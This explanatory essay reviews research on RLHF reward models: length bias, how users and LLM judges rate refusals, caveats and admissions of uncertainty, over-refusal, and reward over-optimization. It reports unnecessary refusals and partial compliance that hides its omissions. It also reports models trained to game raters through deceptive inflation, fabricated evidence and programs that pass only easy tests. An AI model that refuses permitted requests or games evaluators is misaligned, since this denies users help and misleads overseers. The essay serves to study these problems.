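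The Skywork developers noticed that ArmoRM often gave higher scores to answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model than to answers from the 70-billion-parameter versions, which they attributed to a bias in its ratings. They subtracted 0.1 from the small model's scores and 0.05 from those of one of the larger models, then used the adjusted scores to decide which pairs to keep. The adjustment did not change the winner within each pair.

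Labels from a reward model can also turn a slight preference into a unanimous one. ArmoRM scored five answers to each Magpie prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring became the winner and the loser. Suppose the five answers are equally good and ArmoRM slightly favors length. The longest answer then always wins and the shortest always loses, so the labels don't show that the preference was slight. A new reward model trained on these pairs fits them better the further it scores the longer answer above the shorter one, and no finite lead gives the best fit. If people had labeled the same pairs and chosen the longer answer 55% of the time, the best fit would have been a lead of 0.20. In practice, the effect is limited because real answers also differ in quality and developers stop training after a pass or two.

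## Do raters and reward models favour answers that look safe?

Some rule-based pairs in the Skywork collection train a reward model on when to favor a refusal. An answer can also look safe by including a warning or expressing doubt, and discussions of cautious chat models often treat all three as the same thing.

Suppose someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen with a cold remedy. A model could refuse to answer, saying that it can't give medical advice. It could answer and add a caveat, such as advice to check with a pharmacist. Or it could show how far to trust its answer by expressing uncertainty, saying that it isn't sure because some cold remedies already contain ibuprofen. One reply can do more than one of these things, and counting phrases will confuse them. For example, the refusal phrases that had a negative weight in PRISM can appear in a refusal or in a complete answer.

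### How users respond to refusals

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, separated refusals from disclaimers in 49,938 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. Pasch trained a classifier on 3,500 hand-labeled answers, and it was 88% accurate on answers held back for testing. It distinguishes ethical refusals, which cite harm, law or propriety, from technical refusals, which cite a limitation such as having no access to live data. Answers that mention either kind of concern but still attempt the task count as disclaimers.

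Ordinary answers won 36% of their votes, technical refusals 16% and ethical refusals 8%. Ethical refusals tied 41% of the time, probably often because both models had refused. Against ordinary answers, ethical refusals won only 4% of the time and technical refusals 13%.

Many of these refusals seem to have been unnecessary. OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag 70% of the prompts that drew an ethical refusal, including requests for lighthearted jokes and for ways to cheat in video games. Voters were somewhat more tolerant when there was a good reason to refuse, but they still rarely chose the refusal. Refusals won 11% of votes on flagged prompts, compared with 7% on the others. On prompts flagged as seeking help with illegal acts they won 15%, and about half of those votes were ties.

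Longer ethical refusals also won more often, by 9 percentage points for each standard deviation of length, perhaps because the extra text contained a reason or a useful alternative. Length made no detectable difference for technical refusals.

A vote shows which answer a person preferred, but not whether a refusal makes them leave. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied the effect of refusals using public logs of conversations with 15 models. Chat models generate text partly at random, so the same model may refuse a prompt from one user and answer an almost identical prompt from another. Kireyev compared how often users sent another message in each case, which is closer to an experiment than comparing refused and answered prompts in general. The analysis covered only prompts with at least a slight sign of risk, since models seldom refuse the rest.

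Some models appeared in two sets of logs, so there were 19 combinations of model and user population, of which 13 had enough data for a reasonably precise estimate. In seven of the 13, a refusal reduced the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points, with the largest drop for the original GPT-4 from March 2023. The other six showed no clear effect. For GPT-4.1-mini, the estimate was precise and close to zero (−0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to +0.3). For GPT-4o-mini on riskier prompts, the interval ran from −11.5 to +1.8, which does not rule out a substantial drop.

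Continuing a conversation is also an ambiguous sign of satisfaction, since users may leave because they got what they needed or stay to rephrase a request that was refused. Kireyev attributes the one large positive estimate, for GPT-3.5-turbo, to persistent users retrying after refusals.

### LLM judges are more lenient towards ethical refusals

In a second paper, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge the same Arena pairs. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each kind of answer won and lost. The rest were ties.

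| Kind of answer | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36 / 33 | 46 / 44 | 50 / 47 |
| Ethical disclaimer | 38 / 34 | 46 / 46 | 49 / 49 |
| Technical disclaimer | 30 / 39 | 43 / 48 | 44 / 53 |
| Ethical refusal | 8 / 51 | 31 / 50 | 27 / 58 |
| Technical refusal | 16 / 46 | 27 / 59 | 24 / 66 |

Ethical refusals won almost four times as often when GPT-4o was the judge as when users were, but this exaggerates the difference because GPT-4o declared far fewer ties. Wins minus losses is a fairer comparison, since splitting ties evenly between the two answers wouldn't change it. For ethical refusals, this margin was −43 points with users, −19 with GPT-4o and −31 with Llama. For technical refusals, it was −30 with users, −32 with GPT-4o and −42 with Llama.

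The judges were therefore more lenient than users towards ethical refusals, but not towards technical ones. They still chose the other answer over an ethical refusal more often than not. In Pasch's regressions, which adjust for length and for what the other model did, an ethical refusal reduced the chance of winning by 32 percentage points with users, 23 with Llama and 12 with GPT-4o.

Pasch suggests that safety training taught the judges to treat an ethical refusal as responsible behavior, but the study doesn't test this. Another plausible explanation is that Arena's users wanted answers to their own questions, while the judges had no use for the answers. If so, people who rate answers to strangers' prompts, as paid raters usually do, might also be more lenient toward refusals. Having people who didn't write the prompts rate some of the Arena pairs would help separate the two explanations.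 Whichever is right, a developer who trains on GPT-4o's choices will discourage ethical refusals less than one who trains on users' votes.

### Refusing without saying so

A model can avoid answering in full in several ways, including a flat refusal. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared some of these in an experiment with 480 people in the United States. Each participant made two requests to each of four chatbots, which gave 3,840 evaluations in total. The requests sounded neutral, but participants were told to imagine a motive for each one. For example, a participant asking how to make fire without matches imagined either going camping or planning to destroy evidence.

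GPT-4o had written five responses to every request in advance:

- a direct refusal with no reason
- a refusal that explained the reason
- a redirection, which declined but offered related information
- partial compliance, which gave general information without usable details and never mentioned that anything was missing
- full compliance

In some conversations, participants received a full answer to the benign request and one of the other responses to the malicious one, and in others the reverse. They rated each response on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, satisfaction, transparency and frustration.

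Participants liked full answers best, whatever their imagined motive, and direct refusals least. Of the other four responses, they liked partial compliance best. Compared with a full answer, partial compliance lowered positive ratings by less than half as much as a direct refusal did. The paper bases its claim that partial compliance reduces negative perceptions by over 50% on this difference. Motive by itself had almost no effect on the ratings, which depended most on whether the response matched what the participant had expected.

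Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance as a way to combine safety with a good user experience, but their experiment shows only that people rate the appearance of help above an open refusal, not that partial compliance serves them better. The researchers told GPT-4o to write a response that seemed cooperative but was deliberately vague or incomplete. Transparency was one of the positive ratings, so participants apparently found a response that hid its omissions more transparent than one that openly refused. Participants were also playing a role and had no use for the information, whereas a real camper who tried to light a fire with those general remarks would soon notice what was missing.

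The researchers then had five public reward models and an LLM judge, GPT-4o, score the same kinds of response. They used 45 neutral requests like those in the experiment and 440 that sounded harmful but could be harmless in context. Each request came with a benign motive, a malicious motive or no stated motive.

The scores depended heavily on the motive. With a malicious motive attached to a neutral request, most of the scorers switched from favoring full or partial compliance to favoring direct or explained refusals. They also disagreed with one another. On the harmful-sounding requests, two of the reward models ranked full compliance first whatever the motive, while others ranked it lower. Partial compliance often ranked last among the four responses that fell short of a full answer, although participants had liked it best of those four. (This fits awkwardly with the report that scorers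 had favored it on neutral requests before the motive turned malicious, so the pattern can't have held for every model and condition.)

These results don't show a general preference for refusals. Several scorers ranked the direct refusal first when the prompt stated a malicious motive, which many developers would want. The low rank of partial compliance may also be reasonable, since a vague answer is a poor response to a benign request and may still help a malicious user. Two of the reward models came from the Skywork family. If their training included the rule-based safety pairs, it had examples where refusals won and examples where full answers won, but little to teach the models when a partial answer should win.

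### Do caveats raise ratings?

In PRISM's conversations, caution phrases had a weight close to zero, and people did not find answers that contained them any safer. Critics of chat models' caution often say that raters reward safe-looking framing, but if that were so, answers with caveats should do better than similar answers without them.

In the Arena data, answers with ethical disclaimers won 27% of the time against ordinary answers, and those with technical disclaimers won 25%. Roughly a third of Arena votes are ties, so an evenly matched answer wins about a third of the time, and 27% is a moderate disadvantage. Across all votes, answers with ethical disclaimers won 38%, slightly more than ordinary answers did, but some of those wins came against models that had refused. After Pasch adjusted for length, similarity to the prompt and which models wrote the answers, an ethical disclaimer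 lowered the chance of winning by 7 points and raised the chance of losing by 11.

The LLM judges didn't reward these disclaimers either. In the regressions comparing them with users, answers with an ethical disclaimer did 6 points worse with users, 5 points worse with GPT-4o and 11 points worse with Llama.

These votes don't establish that people dislike caveats, because voters may have marked some answers down for what they left out. One answer that Pasch classifies as an ethical disclaimer says that the model doesn't encourage gambling and then supplies the betting formulas the user asked for, but others give only a partial or hypothetical answer after the disclaimer. To measure the effect of the caveat alone, researchers would have to add one to an otherwise identical answer and have people compare the two versions. Varying the subject would also help, because a referral to a doctor may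 be welcome after a question about chest pain and irritating after one about a stubbed toe.

In ordinary conversations, the evidence suggests that caveats don't win votes. An answer with a caveat does far better than a refusal, so a policy that has learned to refuse could raise its score by answering with a caveat. But it would usually do at least as well by answering without one.

Developers can still create a preference for caution through what they ask of their raters. InstructGPT's training instructions put helpfulness first, but the instructions for its final evaluation did not, so the same person could reasonably choose a full answer under the first set and a refusal under the second. A rater who judges only harmlessness has little reason to mark down a useless refusal, because it contains nothing harmful. It is less clear whether that rater would also reward a caveat, since a warning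 at the end of dangerous instructions doesn't make them safe. When a checklist asks for a referral, an answer gets credit for including one even if no rater preferred that answer.

### Admitting uncertainty

A model that doesn't know something can guess, say that it is unsure, or decline to answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond when it declines. They showed 599 Americans questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, along with responses that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written in advance. One group saw nine true and nine false answers. In other groups, either two or four of the 18 responses were refusals, and the rest were split evenly between true and false answers. Some participants saw refusals that gave a reason, either a lack of relevant information or a conflict in the information found.

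Participants were most satisfied with true answers, then false ones, then refusals. False answers scored about 1.5 points above refusals on a five-point scale, even though participants rated them as less accurate than true answers. If a reward model learned from these ratings, the policy would get more reward for guessing than for declining, even if every guess were wrong.

Explaining refusals helped only when they were rare. When two of the 18 responses were refusals, explaining them raised average satisfaction with those two from 1.23 to 1.91. When four were refusals, satisfaction with them rose from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant. Participants who saw two explained refusals were slightly less satisfied on average across all 18 responses than those who saw none (3.21 compared with 3.38).

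Participants didn't rate the system's other answers as any more accurate when it sometimes admitted that it couldn't answer. In this experiment they were right not to, because the researchers had replaced as many true answers as false ones, so half of the remaining answers were still false. A real system that declined mainly when it was likely to be wrong would deserve more trust, but its users would need time to discover that. Participants also had no stake in the answers. Someone who followed false health advice might later wish the model had declined, but a rating given straight after reading can't reflect this.

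Declining for lack of information is the extreme case, since a hedged answer still gives the reader something to use. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, hedging lowered people's confidence, and Nahar and colleagues cite earlier research in which first-person hedges also made people rely less on a language model. Both effects are appropriate when the model is unsure. Hedging becomes a problem if raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hedged right one because they can't tell which is right, and Hosking and colleagues' results on assertive answers make this risk plausible.

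LLM judges may add to the problem. Pasch cites Ye and colleagues (2024), who found that judges tended to favor confidently worded answers. Pasch's comparison also suggests that judges treat caution and uncertainty differently. Both judges were harder on technical refusals, where the model said it couldn't answer, than on ethical refusals, where it said it shouldn't, while users showed the opposite pattern. Technical refusals mostly concern missing tools or data, which isn't quite the same as doubt about a fact. Still, a developer can't assume that a judge with some tolerance for ethical refusals will also reward a model for admitting what it doesn't know.

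### Changing what the reward counts as safe

Models still often refuse on ethical grounds. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, gave 200 harmful prompts to 16 models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models complied fully 17% of the time and partially 4%. When they didn't comply, most models usually called the request wrong or harmful instead of citing a company policy or a technical limit. They often offered or supplied a safer alternative too. Because all the prompts were harmful, the refusal rate isn't evidence of excessive caution. But Arena's users seem to like this kind of moral tone least.

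One response is to stop treating the decision as a choice between answering and refusing. In 2025, OpenAI moved from hard refusals towards what it calls safe completions. Li and colleagues, who credit the idea to Yuan and colleagues (2025), describe it as meeting the user's underlying need without providing harmful details. This resembles partial compliance, but a safe completion can openly state what it leaves out. Someone who asks how to get into a locked car could be told whom to call, and also that the model won't explain how to defeat the lock.

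Such answers will become common only if the reward favors them over refusals, and a reward that measures nothing but harm doesn't. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, use a safety reward of this kind for harmful prompts:

safety of the answer = 1 − (highest harm score that a moderation tool gives the answer)

A bare refusal and a useful answer with no harmful content both score close to 1, so a policy trained on this reward alone could learn to refuse everything. To prevent this, Kim and Kumar mix in harmless prompts and reward helpfulness on those, as scored by a Skywork reward model and GPT-5-mini.

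Their main innovation concerns the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. They argue that models refuse harmless requests partly because this reasoning merely confirms a decision to refuse, without examining what the user might want. For harmful prompts, they therefore add a second reward that pulls in the opposite direction:

reward for the reasoning = the smaller of 0.3 and the reasoning's highest harm score

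A model that reasons harmlessly and refuses receives a total reward of about 1.0. One that works through how the request could cause harm, and then gives a safe answer, can receive up to 1.3. Practice in thinking through harmful requests is meant to make the model better at recognizing harmless ones.

The first version failed because it applied the sum of the two rewards to everything the model had written, so training reinforced the reasoning and the answer together and couldn't assign credit to either. The reasoning on harmful prompts became far more harmful than necessary. The change spread to harmless prompts, where answers became less helpful. Kim and Kumar then rewarded the reasoning only for exploring harm and the answer only for being safe, which made training stable.

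They report that the resulting model, SEAR-1.5B, balanced safety against unnecessary refusals better than other open models of its type and size. It performed about as well as a 7-billion-parameter model trained with an earlier method, and it was more robust to attacks that insert harmful text into the reasoning.

Their evidence for the cause of over-refusal is less direct. They had four other open models respond to 1,000 harmful prompts and found that the reasoning seldom became harmful, but when it did, the final answer tended to be more harmful too. Because all of these prompts deserved caution, the test can't show why models refuse harmless ones. The new reward also leaves part of the original problem in place. On harmful prompts, a safe answer that helps the user still scores no higher than a refusal. On harmless ones, the helpfulness score comes from a reward model and an LLM judge,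 so the trained model can still pick up any bias they have toward long or confident answers.

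## Which answers does training then reinforce?

Training can turn a bonus that most raters would hardly notice into a large change in a model's answers. Suppose the lengths of the reference policy's answers to a prompt are normally distributed, with a mean of 200 words and a standard deviation of 80. All the answers are equally good, but the reward model has learned to add 0.002 to the score for each word. An answer 100 words longer than another then scores 0.2 higher, so under the Bradley-Terry formula raters would choose it 55% of the time.

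### How a small bonus grows

The training objective weighs this bonus against the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. If training raises the mean length by m words without changing the spread, the average reward rises by 0.002 × m. The KL divergence for such a shift is m² divided by twice the variance, which is 80² = 6,400. With β at 0.05, the objective therefore changes by

0.002 × m − 0.05 × m² / 12,800

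The reward grows in proportion to m and the penalty grows with its square, so the first extra words cost almost nothing. The total is highest where one more word would add as much penalty as reward:

m = 0.002 × 6,400 / 0.05 = 256

The trained policy's answers average 456 words, more than twice as many as before, and they are no better. The reference policy would write an answer that long about once in 1,500 attempts, while the trained policy does so half the time. (The exact solution for the trained policy gives the same result, because multiplying a normal distribution by an exponential function of length moves its mean and leaves its width unchanged.)

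The same happens with features an answer either has or lacks. With β at 0.05, a bonus of only 0.12 for lists would raise their share from 8% to about half, roughly the change that Eisenstein and colleagues observed. Raters with a preference that small would choose the list 53% of the time.

The result for length depends heavily on the numbers in the example:

| Change to the example | Rise in mean length |
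|---|---|
| None | 256 words |
| Standard deviation of 40 instead of 80 | 64 words |
| β of 0.5 instead of 0.05 | 26 words |
| No bonus for words beyond the 300th | 109 words |

The standard deviation matters most because it is squared. It has to be measured among answers to the same prompt, since a policy can't raise its score by answering a different question. If most of the variation in length comes from differences between prompts, answers will grow much less.

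Growth in answer length also requires the bonus to continue at greater lengths, so the leveling-off that Zhao and colleagues found beyond about 100 tokens would limit it. A reference policy that never writes more than 300 words can't learn to do so from this objective. If the policy occasionally writes very long answers, length could grow more than it would if answer lengths were normally distributed.

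The assumption that the answers are equal in quality matters less. If quality varied but was unrelated to length, training would improve the answers and still add 256 words. If longer answers tended to be better, length would rise further, and part of the increase would be justified.

If 16 answers are equally good and the reward model adds a bonus for each word, best-of-n selection picks the longest. That answer averages about 341 words whether the bonus is 0.002 or 0.00002 per word.

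### Length in early RLHF experiments

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement from RLHF came from length. They trained Llama-7B models by proximal policy optimization on three sets of comparisons. WebGPT had human ratings. In the set from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, upvotes decided which answer won. RLCD contained dialogue in which a language model had written the winning and losing answers under different prompts, such as an instruction to be unhelpful.

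Training raised both the reward and the length of answers in all three cases. To measure how much of the reward gain came from length, the researchers grouped answers by length into 20-token bands and compared the average reward in each band before and after training. Any gain within a band came from something other than length, and the rest came from a shift towards longer answers.

They then replaced the learned reward with a formula that ignores content:

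reward = 1 − | length / target − 1 |

This reward is highest when an answer is exactly the target length, which they set at 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack Exchange and 120 for RLCD. As a simpler comparison, they also kept the longest of eight answers from the starting model.

| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length before training, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean length after training on the learned reward | 230 | 257 | 94 |
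| Share of the reward gain within length bands | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins against the starting model: learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins against the starting model: length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Wins against the starting model: longest of eight | 48% | 57% | 52% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the reward gain came from the shift to longer answers. That estimate is shaky because few answers from before and after training fell into the same length bands. With a stronger KL penalty, which gave more overlap, 15% of the gain came from within length bands. Stack Exchange answers were already close to the output limit, so they had less room to grow. Longer answers may also have contained more of what people wanted, so the reward model wasn't necessarily rewarding length itself.

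The length reward did about as well as the learned one, but 12 simulated annotators built on OpenAI models judged these comparisons, not people. Singhal and colleagues warn that these annotators may favor length themselves. However, the annotators did not judge by length alone. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight answers was longer than the answers from length training, yet it did no better than chance or only slightly better.

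Removing the KL penalty from length training also made answers much longer on those two collections and lowered their win rates to 53% and 51%. The researchers suggest that the penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to add description to reach the target length. If so, some of the added length was useful, which is plausible for answers that started at 59 or 100 tokens. But on WebGPT, answers from training on the learned reward were almost twice as long as those from length training (230 tokens against 118) and won only two percentage points more often.

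Training also followed the formula only loosely in these runs. Tripling the standard KL penalty should have cut the growth in length to a third. Instead, growth fell from 130 tokens to 20 on WebGPT and from 54 to 47 on Stack Exchange, and rose slightly on RLCD, from 35 to 38.

Singhal and colleagues traced the problem mainly to the reward models. The labels leaned only moderately towards length, since always picking the longer answer would have matched 55.7% of them in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack Exchange and 63.1% in RLCD. But when the reward models scored eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and score was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively.

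To find out why, the researchers tracked each training pair over several passes through the data and recorded how far the reward model scored the preferred answer above the rejected one. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, so the model had learned little from them. When the model was confident, it mostly favored the longer answer. The preferred answer tended to be longer in pairs it got clearly right and shorter in pairs it got clearly wrong. A minority of easy examples seems to have taught the model to rely on length, and it seems to have learned little else from the harder ones.

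Making longer and shorter answers win equally often did not reliably fix the length bias. On WebGPT, it removed the correlation between reward and length, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. On RLCD, a correlation of 0.62 remained after balancing, so imbalanced labels can't be the whole cause.

Fein and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and score among answers to the same prompt in the newer reward models they tested. The 2% figure is therefore evidence of how badly an early reward model could fail, not an estimate for current ones.

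### When a higher score stops meaning a better answer

A policy's reward-model score can keep rising after its answers have stopped improving, a problem called over-optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting human ratings at every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and used the gold model to check the answers.

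The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score was still rising. For best-of-n selection, the gold score followed the curve

gold score = d × (a − b × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = a / 2b and is back at its starting level at d = a / b. For reinforcement learning, the logarithm of d replaces the second d, so the decline is more gradual. Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better gold scores.

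This decline requires either errors that get worse as answers become more unusual or a feature that raises the score while making answers worse. Length is such a feature if each unnecessary word makes an answer worse for the reader. Independent errors in the reward can't explain the decline. Gao and colleagues show that if the smaller model's score equaled the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the measured score but would never fall.

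In these experiments, strengthening the KL penalty stopped the policy sooner but did not change the gold score at any given distance from the reference policy. The researchers caution that this may depend on their training settings. On this evidence, a developer can use β to limit how much answers grow but can't rely on it to make the added words worthwhile.

The gold model substituted for people, but it had learned from InstructGPT's ratings and so may have had biases of its own. If it and the smaller models all favored long answers, longer answers would have counted as an improvement.

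Over-optimization also occurs in direct preference optimization and similar methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fits these methods too, when GPT-4's judgments replace the gold score. Smaller models and models that training kept closer to the reference policy relied more on simple features such as length.

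Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much more optimization a larger set of comparisons can support. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its choices. The achievable gain was roughly proportional to

√ min( log M, K )

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds roughly the logarithm of M, moving further from the reference policy brings no more real improvement and risks over-optimization. Extra data helps slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm and so raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. The theory behind the formula assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of every other answer's, but the formula fitted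 the experiments closely.

Optimizing against an imperfect reward doesn't always make answers less accurate. When Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO, using the unmodified reward from a recent Skywork reward model, Llama's accuracy and expressed confidence stayed at about their original levels. Both this run and the experiments by Singhal and colleagues used small open models, so they are better evidence of how the mechanism works than of how much it has lengthened the answers of large commercial models.

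### When raters see only part of the work

A rater can make no mistakes in reasoning and still reward the wrong behavior if they can't see everything that matters. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens then. In their model, the rater sees part of what an AI agent did, forms a belief about the rest, and rates the agent by the value they expect. Every piece of work thus has a true value and an apparent value, and the difference between them can go either way:

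overestimation = max( 0, apparent value − true value )

underestimation = max( 0, true value − apparent value )

Ordinary RLHF assumes that the rater sees everything, so with enough data it produces the policy with the highest average apparent value. Lang and colleagues compare this policy with the one that has the highest average true value, and define two ways in which it can go wrong:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has higher average overestimation and higher average apparent value. It looks better than it is, and this helps its ratings.
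- **Overjustification:** the policy has lower average underestimation and lower average true value. It corrects the rater's doubts at a real cost.

Their theorem applies when the same work always looks the same to the rater. If the policy that gets the best ratings is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy does not get the best ratings, then RLHF must produce a policy that shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

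For any policy, average apparent value minus average true value equals average overestimation minus average underestimation. A policy that maximizes ratings has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the truly optimal policy, so the gap between its apparent and true values is larger. The gap can grow only if overestimation rises or underestimation falls. Deceptive inflation is a rise in overestimation together with a higher apparent value, and overjustification is a fall in underestimation together with a lower true value.

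In this definition, a policy is "deceptive" if it systematically gives raters false beliefs and gets better ratings as a result, whether or not the model intends to deceive.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to install two software packages, Python and NumPy, and the rater sees only a log. By default, a successful NumPy installation leaves no message. The agent can switch on detailed logging, which proves that the installation worked but produces pages of text that the user would prefer not to see.

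Suppose installing NumPy without mentioning it is worth 10 to the user, installing it with a long log is worth 8, and not installing it is worth 0. A rater who sees no mention of NumPy and thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent skipped it will value the unmentioned installation at 5. The rater will value the version with the long log at 8, so training favors it. This is a case of overjustification, in which the rater's estimate becomes exactly right but the user is worse off by 2.

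Greater trust doesn't necessarily solve the problem. A rater who is 90% sure that a missing message means success will value the quiet installation at 9, which beats the long log. But skipping NumPy also leaves no message, and unlike an attempted installation, it can never produce an error. If installations sometimes fail, skipping looks better than trying, and training leads to deceptive inflation. Using simulated raters, Lang and colleagues found that the agent learned to write long logs for a distrustful rater and to skip the installation for a trusting one.

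In chat, the rater can't see whether the answer is right or complete. Suppose a tenant asks which documents a landlord must provide, and the correct list has five. A rater who suspects something is missing will undervalue a plain list of five. Adding a paragraph on each document and a note on what the law excludes may remove the suspicion, but it also gives the tenant more to read. If the tenant gains nothing from the additions, this is overjustification. Adding four invented documents to make the list look complete would be deceptive inflation.

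Both changes make the answer longer and may raise its rating, so we can't tell from the ratings alone which one a policy has learned. The long explanations in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment could have reassured people about a correct answer or persuaded them of a false one.

The theory also suggests that telling raters to be suspicious of short answers could backfire. Suspicious raters would underestimate those answers more, so a policy could earn more reward by proving that it did the work. It would be better to have raters check the work, because a rater who confirms that the five documents are complete has no reason to prefer the longer version.

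The theorem doesn't measure how much value is lost, and it assumes perfect optimization, unlimited data, and raters whose choices follow the logistic formula exactly. Lang and colleagues also tried to correct the problem by giving the training program an exact model of the rater's beliefs, which led to the truly optimal policy in three of four simulated cases. In practice, developers don't know what each rater believes about the parts the rater can't see.

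### Do people accept more wrong answers after training?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether people become worse at judging a model's answers after the model is trained with RLHF. They used two tasks with known correct answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

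For the questions, the researchers trained Llama-2-7B with two reward models. One was trained on votes in Chatbot Arena, and the other on human judgments of arguments about this kind of question. For programming, they trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B and rewarded it when its program passed the problem's two easiest tests. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had checked programs with only two or three simple tests.

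The evaluators were 35 experienced readers from the freelancing site Upwork and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes for each question and could see the passage. The students had ten minutes for each program and could run it on tests they wrote. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgments, and they weren't told whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

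| | Questions, Arena reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in percentage points | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong answers accepted, before and after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more answers after training, but the answers were correct only slightly more often. To compare wrong answers fairly, Wen and colleagues used only problems that the models got wrong both before and after training. With the task-specific reward, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the answers, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

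The evaluators made at least as much effort when judging the trained model. They used the full three minutes on questions in both conditions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540). Most evaluators got worse at judging, including 90% of those who judged programs, so a few gullible people can't account for the result. When the researchers rewarded the models for being correct instead, correctness improved and wrong answers misled people far less often.

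Training seems to have made some answers look more thorough. In one example, the model argued for a wrong answer about open-access journals. It gave general reasons before training, but afterward it presented two long quotations with figures for the British, American and Australian economies. The evidence was fabricated, but an evaluator wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct. The trained model's arguments were also more consistent, which made them harder to fault. Its programs were less readable, so evaluators had to rely on their own simple tests, which wrong programs often passed. The study did not measure whether length or lists caused any of these effects.

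*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, raises a serious objection to the experiment on questions. It found that the original code cut the passages off after a few hundred tokens, although they averaged about 5,000. By GPT-4o's judgment, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two possible answers and the policy's argument, without the passage. Because the policy usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward models couldn't identify it, training could only improve how convincing the argument sounded.

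Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Arena reward. In the original setup, they also found that the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance, so most of the improvement depended on giving both models the full passage.

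They reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human evaluation. Their result shows that RLHF can make a model more accurate on this task when the necessary information is available, but it doesn't show whether the remaining wrong answers become more persuasive. They don't dispute the general risk, and say that optimizing for user feedback has led to misleading behavior in real products.

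*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say shortening text is common in training software and that many companies can't afford to train on long passages. They withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who lack the time to check a long source.

That is a reasonable model of a hurried rater, and it resembles the situation that Lang and colleagues analyze. But they assume that the policy sees everything, so it could have given the right answer and training led it to do something else. In the experiment on questions, the policy mostly did not have that option. The human results still show that people accept more wrong answers when a model has learned to argue without being able to check the facts. They are weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF has this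 effect on a model that can check them.

This objection applies less to the programming experiment. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs, but Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. The reward in that experiment was a pair of easy tests rather than a model trained on human ratings, so its closest parallel is a checker that confirms a few simple requirements and misses everything else.

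## Do checklists of criteria avoid the problem?

A rubric breaks the judgment of an answer into parts that people can read. For each prompt, a person or a language model writes a list of criteria and gives each one a weight. An LLM judge then decides which criteria an answer meets, and those verdicts become the reward. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, argue that this lets developers see why an answer scored well and choose which qualities to reward. The usual way to combine the verdicts is a weighted sum:

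reward = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and sᵢ is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets it and 0 if not. The reward is the share of the available points that the answer earns. (Some rubrics also list faults with negative weights. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, subtracts those points from an answer's total.)

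Rubrics can favor longer answers, as learned reward models do, even though length doesn't appear in this formula. Most criteria require an answer to include something, and a longer answer has more chances to do so.

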